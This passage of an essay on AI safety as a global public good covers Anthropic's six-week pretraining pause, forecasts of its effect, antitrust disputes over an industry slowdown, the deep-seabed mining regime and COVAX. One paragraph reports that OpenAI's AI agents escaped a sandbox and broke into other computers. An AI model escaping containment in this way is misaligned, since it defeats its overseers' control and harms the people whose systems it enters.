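The public-good argument applies well to chaos and loss of control. If a small group used AI to start a pandemic, or if an AI system escaped all human control, no country could be sure of protecting its own people, so everyone gains from prevention. The argument applies less well to concentrated power, because a government that hopes to hold that power does not see preventing it as a benefit, and may be able to protect its own citizens while it dominates others. The remedies can also conflict, because keeping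 advanced models from weak actors leaves only a few strong actors with access to them.

### Seven versions of the good

In a March 2025 paper for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the Carnegie Endowment and several partner organisations, Blomquist and colleagues collected seven versions of what the public good might be. Four come from documents published in 2024. The Venice statement emphasised technical safety, and the Manhattan Declaration, which Bengio and Alondra Nelson helped put forward, emphasised scientific understanding. A report by Chinese scholars focused on the ability to govern AI, and the UN's advisory body added the means to develop it. Participants in a December 2024 workshop suggested the other three. The last column of the table shows whether each version meets the definition of a public good.

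| Version | What people would share | Does it fit the definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical safety | AI systems that people can control | Yes for catastrophes; less so for the quality of one company's product |
| Scientific understanding | Knowledge of what AI can do and how it can fail | Yes, after publication |
| Governance capabilities | Working rules and institutions | Yes for the know-how; no for trained officials, whose time is limited |
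| Development infrastructure | Equipment, tools and training for building AI | Mostly no |
| Human agency | People's control over their own decisions | Partly, since one country can protect it while another does not |
| Safety knowledge commons | Pooled research and good practice | Yes, after publication |
| Beneficial AI systems | AI that serves humanity's interests | Yes for models that anyone can copy; no for paid services |

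Blomquist and colleagues take a broader view and list non-excludable features for all seven. For development infrastructure, they say that basic AI capabilities are available to all, but this is an aim, and governments and companies can still keep others out. Rich countries may well owe poor ones access to computing power, but the case for it rests on fairness or development rather than on access being a public good, because the owner of a data centre can refuse users.

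Blomquist and colleagues also use "safety" broadly, to include bias and breaches of privacy as well as long-term threats to human control. Some of this is ordinary product quality. A bank that buys an AI system to assess loans will pay more for one that does not leak its customers' records, and the developer can withhold that benefit from people who do not pay. Markets may still supply too little of it, for instance when buyers cannot judge quality, but consumer law has long dealt with such problems. The claim that safety is a *global* public good is much stronger for the catastrophic risks the Venice group had in mind.

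### Who has to act

Who needs to contribute to AI safety depends on the task. Blomquist and colleagues compare shared assessment methods, where total effort counts, to the phase-out of ozone-damaging gases, which needed both the countries that made the gases and those that used them. If too few countries take part in shared assessment, developers may move to places with lighter rules. Basic safeguards and monitoring are a weakest-link task, like watching for new diseases, because an outbreak anywhere can spread, so the best use of money may be helping the country that is furthest behind. For breakthroughs, such as a method of proving that software behaves as intended, resources should go to a few strong teams, on condition that everyone can use the result.

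The Venice proposals follow this pattern fairly closely. A minimum standard for every country strengthens the weakest link, while research funds pay for breakthroughs.

Blomquist and colleagues would start locally where possible. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant led to better safety rules in the United States, which later contributed to international standards. Aviation and food safety developed similarly. This method depends on surviving early accidents and learning from them, so it suits unreliable AI in a power grid better than a system that escapes human control, whose first serious failure could leave no chance to learn.

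They also describe three difficulties with the public-good approach, one of which is that it can dilute responsibility. A handful of companies and states create most of the danger, and people can reasonably demand that they act. If safety becomes everyone's task, those companies and states can wait for a global agreement. The economics does not require this, since a good can benefit everyone while a single polluter has the duty to stop harming it. But diplomats have often had trouble separating the question of who benefits from the question of who must act.

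Safety work can also make AI more capable. Better tools for seeing what happens inside a model help developers catch dangerous behaviour, but may also help them build a stronger model. Governments that would gladly share the safety benefit with a rival may therefore refuse to share the tools. Blomquist and colleagues distinguish work that governments can share with little risk, such as incident reporting, shutdown mechanisms and many tests, from work whose safety and capability benefits are hard to separate, such as research on making advanced systems reliable. For the harder cases, they suggest trusted intermediaries or selective disclosure. The overlap also allows "safety-washing", in which a company presents ordinary progress in capabilities as safety work.

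The third difficulty is fairness to developing countries. They had little part in creating the risk, and strict safety rules could slow their use of AI. Similar worries in climate negotiations produced the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which rich countries have heavier duties. Blomquist and colleagues doubt that governments of poor countries can rely on the promise, made by some people, that safe AI will make every economy so much richer that the division of burdens hardly matters. Without a say now, those countries could miss out on the early benefits and later influence over the rules.

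A related criticism is that, because economists use the idea of a public good to explain where markets fall short, it can make the state seem to have a role only when private incentives fail. Blomquist and colleagues take this point from Nivedita Saksena's 2021 article *Global Justice and the COVID-19 Vaccine*, and they contrast the language of market failure with that of rights. If safety is an underfunded good, a government can respond by spending more, but if people have a right not to be endangered, a particular developer owes them something however much the government spends.

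This goes too far as an objection to the theory. Samuelson's condition sets how much of a public good society should have but not who should provide it, and states run armies without first waiting for a market in defence to fail. The objection is fairer when applied to how people use the theory. Economists usually measure a benefit by what people would pay for it, which gives more weight to the rich, and adding up benefits does not show who receives them. Blomquist and colleagues would meet the criticism by combining the public-good idea with transfers of knowledge and skills, and with clear duties for the leading developers. These additions need some other basis, because they do not follow from the definition of a public good.

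### Two companies slow down

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which makes the public-good argument from inside the industry. They wrote that AI might soon automate AI research, that progress could then outrun people's ability to control it, and that society might need "the option to buy time". But each company and country, they wrote, was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to create the technical and political tools for pacing AI progress.

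In September 2026 OpenAI paused training for the second time because its AI agents had escaped from a sandbox, a closed test environment, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says its AI agents escaped a secure 'sandbox' again* (2026). The company had strong reasons of its own to pause, since an agent that breaks into other people's computers exposes its maker to lawsuits, regulatory action and embarrassment. The episode is therefore weak evidence of whether a company will pay for safety that mainly benefits others.

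Anthropic's decision is a better test. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from an enormous body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the explanation that Anthropic wanted time to protect its model weights better and to improve alignment, which means getting a model to act as its developers intend. No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

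As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days after developing a new frontier model before using it to help build more capable ones. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law requiring a longer wait, as part of a framework that also includes risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators with access like an employee's.

### How six weeks became three days

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, estimated that the pretraining delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5 to 7 per cent of six weeks (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

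The group's model simulates a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors. The forecasters judge a policy by comparing when AI would reach certain milestones with and without it. One milestone is a "superhuman AI researcher", which can fully automate AI research. A later one is AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. Many inputs are uncertain, so the model gives a wide range of possible delays for each policy, and the published figure is the middle of that range.

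The effective delay is shorter than six weeks mainly because Anthropic did not stop its research. While one pretraining run is on hold, staff can keep improving their methods and refining existing models, and the company can use its chips for other work. Staff can apply what they learn to the run that starts in January, so the eventual model may be almost as advanced as if the company had never waited.

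A waiting period does more because it slows the loop itself with each new model. Suppose a company needs five generations of models to reach a milestone and must wait 14 days before using each one. During each wait, its researchers use the previous model and work at 60 per cent of the speed the new one would allow. Each wait then delays the company by 40 per cent of 14 days, or 5.6 days, and five waits delay it by 28 days. These numbers are invented, but *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) describes the same mechanism and uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability.

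| Measure | Superhuman AI researcher | Nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 months or more | 126 days |
| 90-day wait | About 2 months or more | Up to about 5 months | Not estimated |

The first two columns come from Lifland and the third from Gould and Bostock. Lifland gives a single range for waits of 60 to 90 days. His figures for the longer waits generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. In the first essay on pacing, published in September, Amodei had hoped that slowing down might gain "an extra year or two", and none of these measures comes near that.

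The estimates deserve some caution because both sets come from one model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation, and because Lifland favours a much longer pause than Amodei does. The model also depends on how fast AI is already accelerating research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, brought their forecast for a superhuman AI researcher forward to 2027 after the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times.

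More importantly, the model measures time, while Anthropic said it wanted better security and alignment. If six weeks of work keep a thief from stealing the weights, the delay was worthwhile even if dangerous AI arrives on the same day it would have otherwise. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much the work achieved. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks refining the results anyway.

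### Free riding or something else

Anthropic's delay had an effect of only two to three days because the company postponed a pretraining run while continuing its research. This small effect is not evidence of free riding, since Anthropic bore the burden of its own delay and the gain would probably still have been small if every company had done the same.

Anthropic waits 14 days but proposes that the law make everyone wait 60 to 90. One would expect this gap from a company that values shared restraint but cannot wait that long alone. The gap is weak evidence of this, since 14 days may also be a sensible length for a first trial.

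The first dangerous system appears when the fastest developer builds it, so the date depends on the least patient company. Suppose that Anthropic would build one on 1 June and its closest rival on 3 June. If Anthropic alone slows down by ten days, the first such system arrives only two days later. Slowing down is therefore a weakest-link task, and the companies lack an agreed pace. Free riding is not quite the right name for this problem, because a company cannot rely on a patient competitor to delay the system on its behalf.

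The advantage of coming first makes agreement harder than in an ordinary weakest-link case, because a company that waits may lose its lead to a rival it trusts less. Roger Dearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, illustrates this with rough odds. If a company thinks the chance of a good outcome is 80 per cent when it leads but only 60 per cent when a rival does, stopping alone looks unwise. Two companies could each believe this about the other, although they cannot both be right. Both would then race, even if slowing down together would raise the odds to 90 per cent.

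Amodei thinks competition can also encourage companies to act responsibly. In what Amodei calls a "Race to the Top", a company that behaves responsibly attracts better staff, and its rivals copy it to keep up. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and reports that those companies then take more interest in that practice. Economists would say the company offers a private good, such as an attractive workplace or a trusted product, and supplies some of the public good along with it.

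Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to a Reuters report relayed in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). One morning's price is weak evidence, especially as the shares had dipped below their original offer price the week before, but it fits the idea that moderate restraint can pay for itself. Better security for model weights can certainly pay for itself, because it protects the company's most valuable property.

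This mechanism is limited because a company will supply safety only while doing so helps it recruit staff, win customers or protect assets, and the world may need far more. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a leading company pulls others towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices, and that the best current practices are still badly inadequate. Amodei admits that being ahead gives a company more influence but also speeds up the field.

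In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says that liability alone will not ensure safety. He wants companies to pay for harm they cause through a lack of reasonable care, but he also wants regulation. The head of a company with a great deal to lose from regulation therefore accepts that property and contract law need supplementing, but not that they need replacing.

### When competitors agree to slow down

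If companies need an agreed pace, they could try to set one themselves. On 12 September 2026 Amodei called for the industry to cooperate on slowing down. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, as Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* want to represent paying subscribers across the United States.

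The plaintiffs make a standard antitrust argument that when rivals agree to produce less, or to improve their products more slowly, customers get less for their money. They allege that the public exchange on 12 September amounted to such an agreement, which began to take shape with the employees' statement in July. They object to private agreement as a "shortcut", but not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on the claims. The plaintiffs may find it hard to show that executives who praised an essay had made an agreement, or that subscribers had lost anything within a week.

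The dispute exposes a conflict between two parts of economics. The usual solution to a collective problem is a binding agreement among the people who cause it. In the earlier example, ten companies each gained by skipping safety tests but all ended up worse off, so an agreement to test would have helped everyone. But the companies could also agree to release weaker products and spend less on research, and call that safety, so a judge would have to distinguish between the two kinds of agreement.

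Amodei foresaw the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome consistent federal safety requirements but saw no need to wait for an exemption before starting work. The two positions differ less than they seem to. A company can publish research, improve its safeguards and pause its training without anyone's permission, and both companies did. But a joint promise to hold back their best models carries much more legal risk.

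Most specialists who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, opposed a formal antitrust exemption. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) quotes them anonymously and gives no numbers, so it is a collection of expert opinions, not a survey. The most common view was that existing law can cope but guidance would help. American courts judge many agreements by a "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Companies can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would object, and two respondents thought this procedure could help with AI safety.

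One respondent said that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another doubted that the rule of reason could help, because it weighs benefits to competition, and safety is a different kind of benefit. This respondent cited a 1978 case in which an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, and the Supreme Court rejected that defense. If the same reasoning applies to AI, a slowdown might be unlawful even if the companies sincerely and correctly believed it would save lives. The respondent still preferred guidance to an exemption, because agencies can change guidance more easily as the technology develops. Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, is less concerned. He argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that several existing routes allow some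 joint safety work.

An antitrust exemption has faced political opposition. Senators had at one point secured a narrow one in the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*), but after the September essay the mood was hostile. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would grant one to such powerful companies. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, questioned the sincerity of companies that asked for both regulation and an exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). By October the Trump administration was calling the request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls it "a ruse".

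These critics are right that a shared speed limit would protect the companies that are already ahead, but their objection applies to limits that companies set themselves. A legislature can impose the same limit on everyone without any agreement between competitors. One of the Chamber's respondents recommended such regulation in advance because developers' incentives could not be trusted. President Trump rejected calls for regulation in September, but according to Amodei, a later White House accord on superintelligence advocated industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators.

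An American exemption or statute would not determine how fast Chinese developers move, and Amodei says they are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind. He believes that the right choices can make the risks "very small" and that a full pause is neither feasible nor desirable. Lifland replies that making the risks that small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require a deal with China. So far the White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

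## The deep seabed as the common heritage of mankind

Agreeing on a pace for AI development would leave AI with its present owners. International law went much further with the minerals of the deep seabed, making them the common heritage of mankind before anyone had mined them commercially. Under this legal status, no state or person may own a resource, and everyone is to share its benefits. The 1979 Moon Agreement uses the same phrase, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it, and states have built a full institution around the idea only for the seabed.

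The best-known minerals of the deep seabed are polymetallic nodules, which lie on the seafloor or half-buried in it and contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026*, 2026). Nodules of the same grade are interchangeable, and once one ship collects a nodule, no other ship can. Crowcroft and Nakib wanted to move away from rules for "fungible material goods", yet the most ambitious legal regime for pan-human interests governs such a good. Nodules got special treatment because they lie beyond every country's borders, where no national property law applied.

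### Humanity as landlord

Anyone may fish on the high seas, and by the 1960s it seemed that anyone might also collect nodules from the seabed below. In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the UN, warned that the countries with the best technology would take the seabed for themselves. The UN General Assembly declared it the common heritage of mankind in 1970, but governments took another twelve years to agree on a treaty, the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. According to the International Seabed Authority (2022), Part XI, which covers the seabed, was the longest part of the treaty and the hardest to negotiate.

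The United Nations' *Section 2. Principles Governing the Area* sets out the core rules. No state may claim sovereignty over the international seabed, and no state, company or person may appropriate any of it. Other states must not recognise such claims. All rights in the minerals belong to mankind as a whole, and the International Seabed Authority, an intergovernmental body, acts on mankind's behalf. To explore or mine, a company needs a contract with the Authority and a member state as its sponsor. The Authority must protect the marine environment and share the financial benefits equitably, with particular regard to developing countries.

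Nobody can sell minerals that are still in the seabed, but a miner who recovers them under the rules owns them and can sell them like any other ore. In Calabresi and Melamed's terms, an inalienability rule protects the minerals until they are recovered, and a property rule protects them afterwards. Common heritage therefore leaves room for a market, with humanity in the position of a landlord who grants mining leases and collects royalties.

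Governments make the decisions of the International Seabed Authority, which manages deep-seabed minerals on humanity's behalf. Every member sits in the Assembly, which elects a Council of 36. A Legal and Technical Commission of 41 members examines applications. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea also provided for a mining company, called the Enterprise, to act for humanity.

### One cuts, the other chooses

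The Enterprise and the developing countries needed somewhere to mine, but a company that has surveyed the seabed knows far more about it than the Authority does. The company could keep the best ground and hand over the worst. The reserved-area rule addresses this by having the company divide the area in two and letting the Authority choose which part to reserve.

As the International Seabed Authority (2024) explains, a nodule applicant from a developed state must propose an area large enough for two mining operations, up to 150,000 square kilometres. The applicant divides it into two parts of equal estimated commercial value and supplies the survey data to support the estimate. The Commission checks the data and recommends which part the applicant should get. The other part goes into a "site bank" for the Enterprise and developing countries.

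The two parts need not be the same size. Suppose a company has found one site of 50,000 square kilometres with 12 kilograms of nodules per square metre, and another of 75,000 square kilometres with 8 kilograms per square metre. Each site holds 600 million tonnes, so the division is fair if the metal content and mining costs are also the same. A company that exaggerated the value of the second site would risk getting that site itself.

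Under the rule, contractors had contributed about 1.39 million square kilometres of nodule areas by 2024, and companies sponsored by seven developing states had taken up about 502,000 of them. For example, a British company contributed 58,280 square kilometres in 2013, and a Singaporean company later obtained the exploration rights to all of it. The rule is weaker for other minerals because applicants may instead offer the Enterprise a future stake in a joint venture, as every applicant for polymetallic sulphides has done.

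However, a state does not necessarily own the company it sponsors. Nauru and Tonga sponsor two companies that hold about 150,000 square kilometres of formerly reserved seabed. *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) notes that both are subsidiaries of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm. China contributed a reserved area and later obtained another through a different state company. The rule could not provide small countries with ships or capital, but it gave them something valuable to offer a partner.

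### The price of winning over industrial states

President Reagan refused to sign the Convention in 1982 because of Part XI, and most other industrial countries also stayed out. By 1994 enough states had ratified the Convention to bring it into force, but hardly any of them could mine the deep sea. Governments therefore rewrote the seabed rules in the United Nations' *Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (1994), which overrides the original text wherever the two conflict. The General Assembly adopted the Agreement by 121 votes to none, with seven abstentions.

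| | Part XI in 1982 | After the 1994 Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The Enterprise | Member states help finance its first mine | They owe it nothing, and it must start with joint ventures |
| Technology | Contractors must transfer it to the Enterprise and developing countries | Those who want it seek it on the open market |
| Output | The Authority can limit it to protect mines on land | No limits; "sound commercial principles" apply |
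| Council votes | Two-thirds, three-quarters or consensus, depending on the question | Two-thirds, but a majority in any of four chambers can block |
| Revision | A later conference can amend the regime for all members | No such conference |

The new voting rule matters most for a powerful country. The chamber for major consumers of the minerals has only four members, so three of them can block a decision that the other 33 Council members support. One of the four seats is reserved for the state that had the largest economy when the Convention came into force, which means the United States, if it ever joins. Members elected Italy to this group in July 2026 on the understanding that it would give up its seat if the United States joined.

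The Agreement kept the ban on appropriation, the reserved areas and the duty to share. It gave up most of the means by which humanity was to mine the seabed for itself, and the Enterprise, the body meant to do that mining, now has an interim director-general but does not operate a mine. This was a heavy loss to the original design, but probably a sensible trade. A regime closer to that design would have bound mainly countries that lacked the means to break it, whereas the revised one brought in nearly every industrial state except the United States, even though negotiators had made many of the changes to win it over.

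### Thirty-two years without a mine

The Authority had 172 members in July 2026. It has issued 31 exploration contracts to 21 contractors, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026). It adopted rules for exploring nodules in 2000 and for two other kinds of deposit in 2010 and 2012. It still has no rules for commercial mining, although a first working draft appeared in 2016. In July 2026, delegates were working on the third revision of a consolidated text and invited further written proposals by 1 October.

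The 1994 Agreement has a clause against such delay. A state whose company intends to mine can ask the Council to finish the rules within two years, after which the Council must consider an application even without them. Nauru used the clause in 2021, but the rules were still unfinished when the deadline passed in July 2023. Some members are in no hurry to finish them, since 46 countries now want a moratorium or precautionary pause on mining until scientists know more about the damage it would do.

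Commercial mining has not begun, so humanity has received no share of mining proceeds. Contractors have trained people from developing countries, which is a real but small benefit. Meanwhile, members pay contributions to the Authority, whose proposed budget for 2027 and 2028 is about $30.7 million. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that 49 members are at least two years behind on their contributions and that six of them have never paid.

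The Authority has not settled how it would divide the proceeds either. *ISA rules leave seabed mining stuck without benefit sharing* recounts that its Finance Committee produced a first draft framework only in 2024. Early income would go first to the Authority's own costs and to developing countries whose mines on land lose business. Oceans North, a conservation group that opposes a rush to mine, told delegates about a model in which land-based producers lose $1.9 billion in a peak year of seabed mining, far more than the Authority might earn that year. The result depends on uncertain metal prices, but it raises the possibility that mining the common heritage would leave some poor countries worse off.

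If the Authority had $100 million a year to divide equally, each of the world's eight billion people would receive just over one cent. That is one practical reason for the Common Heritage Fund, which the International Seabed Authority (2024) has been developing to pay for common purposes. Greenpeace (2026) describes these purposes as research, training and capacity-building, and distinguishes this model from direct redistribution of money. In July, Costa Rica and several other members asked the Authority to study all the options before mining starts.

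### The American route

The United States has had its own seabed mining law since 1980 but hardly used it until recently. In March 2025 The Metals Company announced that its American subsidiary would apply under that law to mine in international waters. On 24 April President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up such permits, and the company applied within days. Leticia Carvalho, the Authority's secretary-general, had already warned that unilateral mining would violate international law.

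American governments have long held that a country outside the treaty keeps its freedom to mine the high seas, while most of the treaty's members regard the ban on appropriation as binding on everyone. Van Dyke and Yuen (1982), in *"Common Heritage" v. "Freedom of the High Seas"*, pointed to logical problems in the American position and practical difficulties for companies that relied on it. One difficulty is that everybody has the same freedom to collect nodules. An American licence can keep other American companies off a site, but it does not bind a Chinese one. A miner who needs exclusive rights to a site therefore needs other countries to recognise them, and the Authority's contracts provide that recognition.

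JD Supra's *Deep sea mining in 2026* reports that the American application covers about 65,000 square kilometres and overlaps areas that the company's own subsidiaries hold under contracts with the Authority. Together, applications under the American law also overlap about 80,000 square kilometres of reserved areas. If the United States grants them, the site bank for developing countries would be among the first things harmed.

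The Authority opened an inquiry into whether its contractors were breaking their obligations. The Nauru and Tonga subsidiaries responded by suing the Authority before the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, in the first contested cases the tribunal's seabed chamber had heard. On 18 July 2026 the chamber ordered the Authority to follow due process and explain its procedures to the companies (ITLOS, *Nauru Ocean Resources Inc v International Seabed Authority*, 2026). The Metals Company (2026) welcomed the order as protection of its subsidiaries' rights. Oceanographic's *Deep sea mining* treated it as a defeat for the company, because the inquiry can continue. Both readings have some merit, and the chamber has yet to decide the case itself.

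Two days later the Council extended the Nauru company's exploration contract, by five years according to the Pacific news service PINA. Several members stressed that the extension did not judge the company's conduct. The Council had little discretion to refuse, since the 1994 Agreement entitles a contractor to an extension if it has tried in good faith to do its work but could not finish for reasons beyond its control, or if economic conditions do not yet justify mining. Greenpeace questioned whether the company had acted in good faith, arguing that data gathered under the contract had been used in the American application. The same corporate group thus holds exploration rights granted on behalf of humanity while asking the United States for rights to some of the same seabed.

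As far as the latest reports show, the United States has not yet granted The Metals Company an exploration licence or a commercial permit. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration certified the exploration application, and conservation groups sued on 30 September because the agency had not published the supporting documents. The Center for Biological Diversity (2026) gives their side in *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*. On 9 November the company said it expected both decisions by mid-December (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026). Later that month the Trump administration awarded exploration leases for which a company had bid $6 million, but they cover American federal waters, where the common heritage rules do not apply (Tomassoni, *Trump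 Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*, 2026).

If the United States licenses mining in international waters, the Authority cannot send anyone to stop the ships. Its members can refuse to recognise the miner's title and restrain their own companies from taking part. These measures could hurt a business that needs foreign investors, refineries and customers, but they depend on members giving up profitable work. Korea Zinc, whose home state sits on the Authority's Council, invested $85.2 million in The Metals Company in June 2025. In July 2026 the Assembly could not agree to ask the tribunal for an opinion on the legal consequences of mining outside the treaty.

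### What would carry over to AI

Crowcroft and Nakib come close to claiming common heritage status for AI when they liken public data to oxygen and hope for an intelligence that nobody owns. A treaty would have to be more specific, because each part of AI differs from seabed nodules in its own way.

| | Nodules | Chips | Model weights | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can inspectors find it? | Yes, at known coordinates | Usually, in large data centres | Often not, once someone has copied them | Copies are too widespread to track |
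| Did it have owners before any treaty? | No | Yes | Yes | Much of it did |

A ban on appropriating model weights would be much harder to enforce than Part XI, because a copied model is easy to hide, while a mining ship has to work above its site for months in view of satellites and rivals. Even Part XI is already proving difficult to enforce against a company that announces its plans to its shareholders.

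The reserved-area rule does not transfer well to AI either. Cut-and-choose is a way to divide something that two parties cannot both have. Model weights do not need to be divided, because a developer can hand over a perfect copy and keep the original. Chips can be divided, but an AI company would be giving up half of a data centre it had paid for, whereas a seabed applicant gives up ground it never owned. A poor country that received the computing capacity might well lease it to a foreign company, much as Nauru and Tonga sponsored subsidiaries of a Canadian one.

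Training data is the most natural candidate for common heritage status, because so much of it came from the public. UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, set a precedent for treating information this way in 1997, when it declared the human genome the heritage of humanity "in a symbolic sense". The declaration created no authority to manage access, and the American patent office kept granting patents on isolated human genes until the Supreme Court ruled against them in 2013. A similar declaration about the public web would be easy to adopt and would probably change as little. A binding one would have to override the copyrights of publishers and authors, many of whom want payment from AI companies, not a transfer of their rights to mankind.

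Timing also weakens the comparison with AI. In 1970 nobody owned a seabed mine, yet industrial states still held out for 24 years until they got better terms. AI already has owners with enormous sums at stake and governments that see it as a source of power. The slow work on the mining rules also did limited harm while mining was unprofitable. If an authority spent ten years drafting rules for AI, it would finish long after companies had replaced the systems the rules were written for.

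The Authority's two jobs also conflict. It has to protect the seabed and share the income from mining it, but there is no income unless it lets someone mine. An AI authority funded by a share of developers' profits would face the same conflict whenever a pause was needed for safety. Governments could avoid this by paying for the regulator separately from the fund that shares the gains.

Part XI requires each state to make sure that the companies it sponsors obey the rules, and a state may be liable for damage if it fails to take the necessary measures. This duty does not depend on the common heritage principle, and it would suit AI rather well. Every large AI developer has a home government that could accept the same duty, though it would bind only the governments that agreed to it.

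## Covid-19 vaccines as a declared global public good

In May 2020 President Xi Jinping promised that a Chinese Covid-19 vaccine would be a global public good, and Emmanuel Macron and Ursula von der Leyen spoke of vaccines in similar terms. Companies made billions of doses, but they kept their patents and trade secrets and sold the doses under contract, mostly to governments that could pay early. Humanity never acquired a legal claim to the doses like the one the seabed treaty gave it to minerals that nobody has yet mined commercially.

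The World Health Assembly, where member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) meet, was more careful in a resolution adopted that same week. It used the phrase "global public good" for extensive immunisation against Covid-19, not for the vaccine.

### The recipe and the doses

A vaccine's recipe (its design and manufacturing instructions) is non-rival, but patents and secrecy make it a club good in practice. A dose is a private good. The public good is less disease in circulation and fewer chances for a new variant to develop, which widespread vaccination can bring about. AI has a similar structure, with model weights corresponding to the recipe and compute to the doses.

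COVAX, the main international scheme for sharing the vaccines, used the slogan "no one is safe until everyone is safe". Gavi (2023), the vaccine alliance that ran its purchasing, repeated the slogan when the scheme closed. The slogan was only partly true. The vaccines protected people against severe illness much better than against infection, so a rich government could get most of what its voters wanted by vaccinating its own population. Variants from abroad remained a danger, but an uncertain one. A government that put its own citizens first was therefore buying a private good during a shortage, rather than free riding in the usual sense.

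### How COVAX planned to share them

Gavi, WHO and the vaccine research funder CEPI started COVAX in 2020, which eventually had 193 participants. The participants hoped that buying together would protect them against backing the wrong vaccine. If each of ten candidates has a 30 per cent chance of success, independently of the others, a buyer with contracts for all ten has a 97 per cent chance of getting at least one vaccine that works. Few countries could afford ten contracts on their own.

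Richer members of COVAX, called self-financing countries, paid part of the cost up front and promised to buy their allocation. In return, COVAX guaranteed them enough doses for 20 per cent of their people, according to *International Collaboration to Ensure Equitable Access to Vaccines for COVID‐19*. Donors paid for 92 poorer members, whose allocation also covered up to 20 per cent of their people, according to *COVAX and equitable access to COVID-19 vaccines*. *Public Health and Political Corporate Social Responsibility* describes WHO's principles, under which the first doses would go to all countries in proportion to population.

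Self-financing members could still sign their own contracts with manufacturers, and COVAX encouraged them to treat their allocation as insurance. This probably attracted some countries that would otherwise have stayed out, but COVAX then had to compete with its own members for doses.

Allocation by population also had a flaw, because it ignored the doses countries got elsewhere. Suppose two countries have ten million people each, one has already bought enough vaccine for everybody, and COVAX has four million doses to distribute. Equal shares would give two doses to 10 per cent of people in each country, including the one that needs none, while sending everything to the second country would cover 20 per cent of its people. *COVAX Facility and AMC Formative Review and Baseline Study* (Cooper, Jain and colleagues, 2023), an independent evaluation, found that COVAX left other sources of supply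 out of its calculations until September 2021.

### Half the target

COVAX aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 and delivered just under one billion. It had a promising start, with a lower-income country giving its first COVAX doses 39 days after the first vaccination in a high-income one, whereas poor countries usually wait years for a new vaccine. The 92 poorer members came closer to their target, receiving 833 million of the 950 million doses intended for them, but most of these arrived late in the year. The low-income countries among them had few other sources while they waited, since they got 79 per cent of their vaccine from COVAX in 2021.

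By 24 January 2022, only 9.7 per cent of people in low-income countries had received at least one dose, compared with more than two-thirds in high-income countries. Earlier that month, 36 of WHO's 194 member states had vaccinated less than 10 per cent of their people, according to WHO figures reported by Health Policy Watch.

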